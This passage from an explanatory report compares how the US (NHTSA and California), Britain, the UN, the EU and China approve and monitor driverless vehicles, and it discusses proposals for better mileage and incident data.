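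A company whose vehicle doesn't meet a federal equipment standard needs an exemption. To get one, it must show an equivalent level of safety, and it can then sell up to 2,500 such vehicles a year, according to Land Line's *NHTSA proposes additional automated vehicle rules* (2025). In the summer of 2026, NHTSA moved to let Zoox deploy up to that number annually for two years (Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026). A Zoox has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needs a federal safety review that a Waymo with ordinary controls doesn't, although software drives both.

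So far, NHTSA has made more progress on removing old requirements than on writing new ones. In June 2026, it proposed allowing driverless vehicles without a brake pedal. On the same day, it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In October, it proposed easing some lighting rules for automated vehicles, and it scheduled an early December workshop on exemptions and other regulation (Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026)).

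A federal standard for driving behaviour is still a plan. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA has started a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to gather data for a national standard. For now, it relies on recalls and other enforcement after something has gone wrong.

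#### California

California requires a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Under the state's 2026 rules, cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. That distance is enough to find common faults but not to measure a crash rate. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles.

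California gets more evidence once the cars are in service. Since July 2026, police have been able to report a driverless car's traffic violation to its company, which then has 72 hours to give the DMV details, or 24 hours in serious cases, according to SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026). The company must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The rules expand reporting of mileage and collisions, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Companies must also report hard braking, which could reveal some injuries missing from crash reports.

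From 2028, local authorities will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)). A shorter delay wouldn't trigger the fine, even if a patient died as a result.

The DMV's power to restrict permits matters more. It imposed November's freeway ban on Waymo by changing the company's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, but the DMV was concerned about construction workers in closed lanes. Its decision was therefore closer to the standard of no unreasonable risk to any group than to a comparison with the average driver.

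The DMV said it would lift the ban only after Waymo showed it had corrected the problem. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the order also bars Waymo from testing its driverless cars on those freeways. Waymo therefore has to gather that evidence elsewhere, such as in simulation, on closed tracks or in other states. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says Waymo may test on freeways outside California with safety drivers.

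#### Britain

Britain plans two checks before a self-driving car goes into service. Type approval tests whether the vehicle meets technical requirements, and authorisation tests whether it can travel safely and legally without a driver. The Transport Secretary must consider the safety principles when deciding whether to authorise a car, and must publish an annual report on how authorised cars perform.

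Much of this is unfinished. Consultation on the principles closed in September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, says the government expects the full framework by late 2027. A pilot programme has been running since May 2026 to gather evidence on the road, according to Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026).

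#### The United Nations and Europe

In June 2026, a UN vehicle-safety forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One is for countries that use type approval, including Britain and the members of the European Union, where a national authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Britain's Department for Transport expected these rules to take effect in early 2027. The other set, a global technical regulation, applies only in countries that have written it into their own law, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It therefore doesn't yet bind companies in the United States or China.

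Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after approval, according to UN News (2026). They must also submit a safety case, report serious incidents and fit a recorder for safety data (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The rules don't cover driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so Tesla's supervised system needs a separate approval.

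The UN and NHTSA are moving toward different approaches. The UN rules put more weight on the safety case and later monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA's Morrison wants objective tests that let a manufacturer know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Objective tests are harder to dispute, but a company can train its software to pass them, and no list of tests covers everything that happens on the road. A safety case can cover more, but it requires an authority with the staff and skill to find its weaknesses. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

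The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer supplies the safety evidence, and a national authority and its appointed testing body check it. As first adopted, the rules limited approval to small production runs, and member countries kept control over where the vehicles could operate.

#### China

China has introduced automated driving mainly through pilot programs. Under national rules from November 2023, a carmaker and a fleet operator apply together with a host city. The carmaker tests the vehicle and assesses its safety, and national ministries decide whether to approve it and on what conditions. Cities also issue permits for robotaxi services, so requirements can differ between, for example, Wuhan and Beijing.

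### Proposals for better data

Approval can't show whether a fleet stays safe as its software changes and it moves into new cities. IIHS has asked that every company report its mileage by month and place, which would provide part of the missing evidence.

Monthly mileage would help researchers find a bad software release. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month and normally averages 4 crashes per million miles, but a faulty update in June causes 11 extra crashes. June's rate is 15 per million miles, while the rate for the year rises only from 4 to 4.9. Monthly crash counts without mileage would show the increase, but researchers couldn't tell whether the fleet had just driven nearly four times as far in June. Location matters too, because a fleet's crash rate can fall when it does more of its driving in an easier city.

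Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios. The industry's association has proposed a national data repository, but outsiders could use it to compare companies only if it included every company's mileage.

Shladover would go further and require companies to report near misses, violent manoeuvres and every human takeover. These events are much more common than crashes, so they could reveal a problem sooner. Takeovers would need a careful definition, though, because their number also depends on safety drivers' instructions.

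California's new rules provide some of this information, along with mileage, but only for one state.
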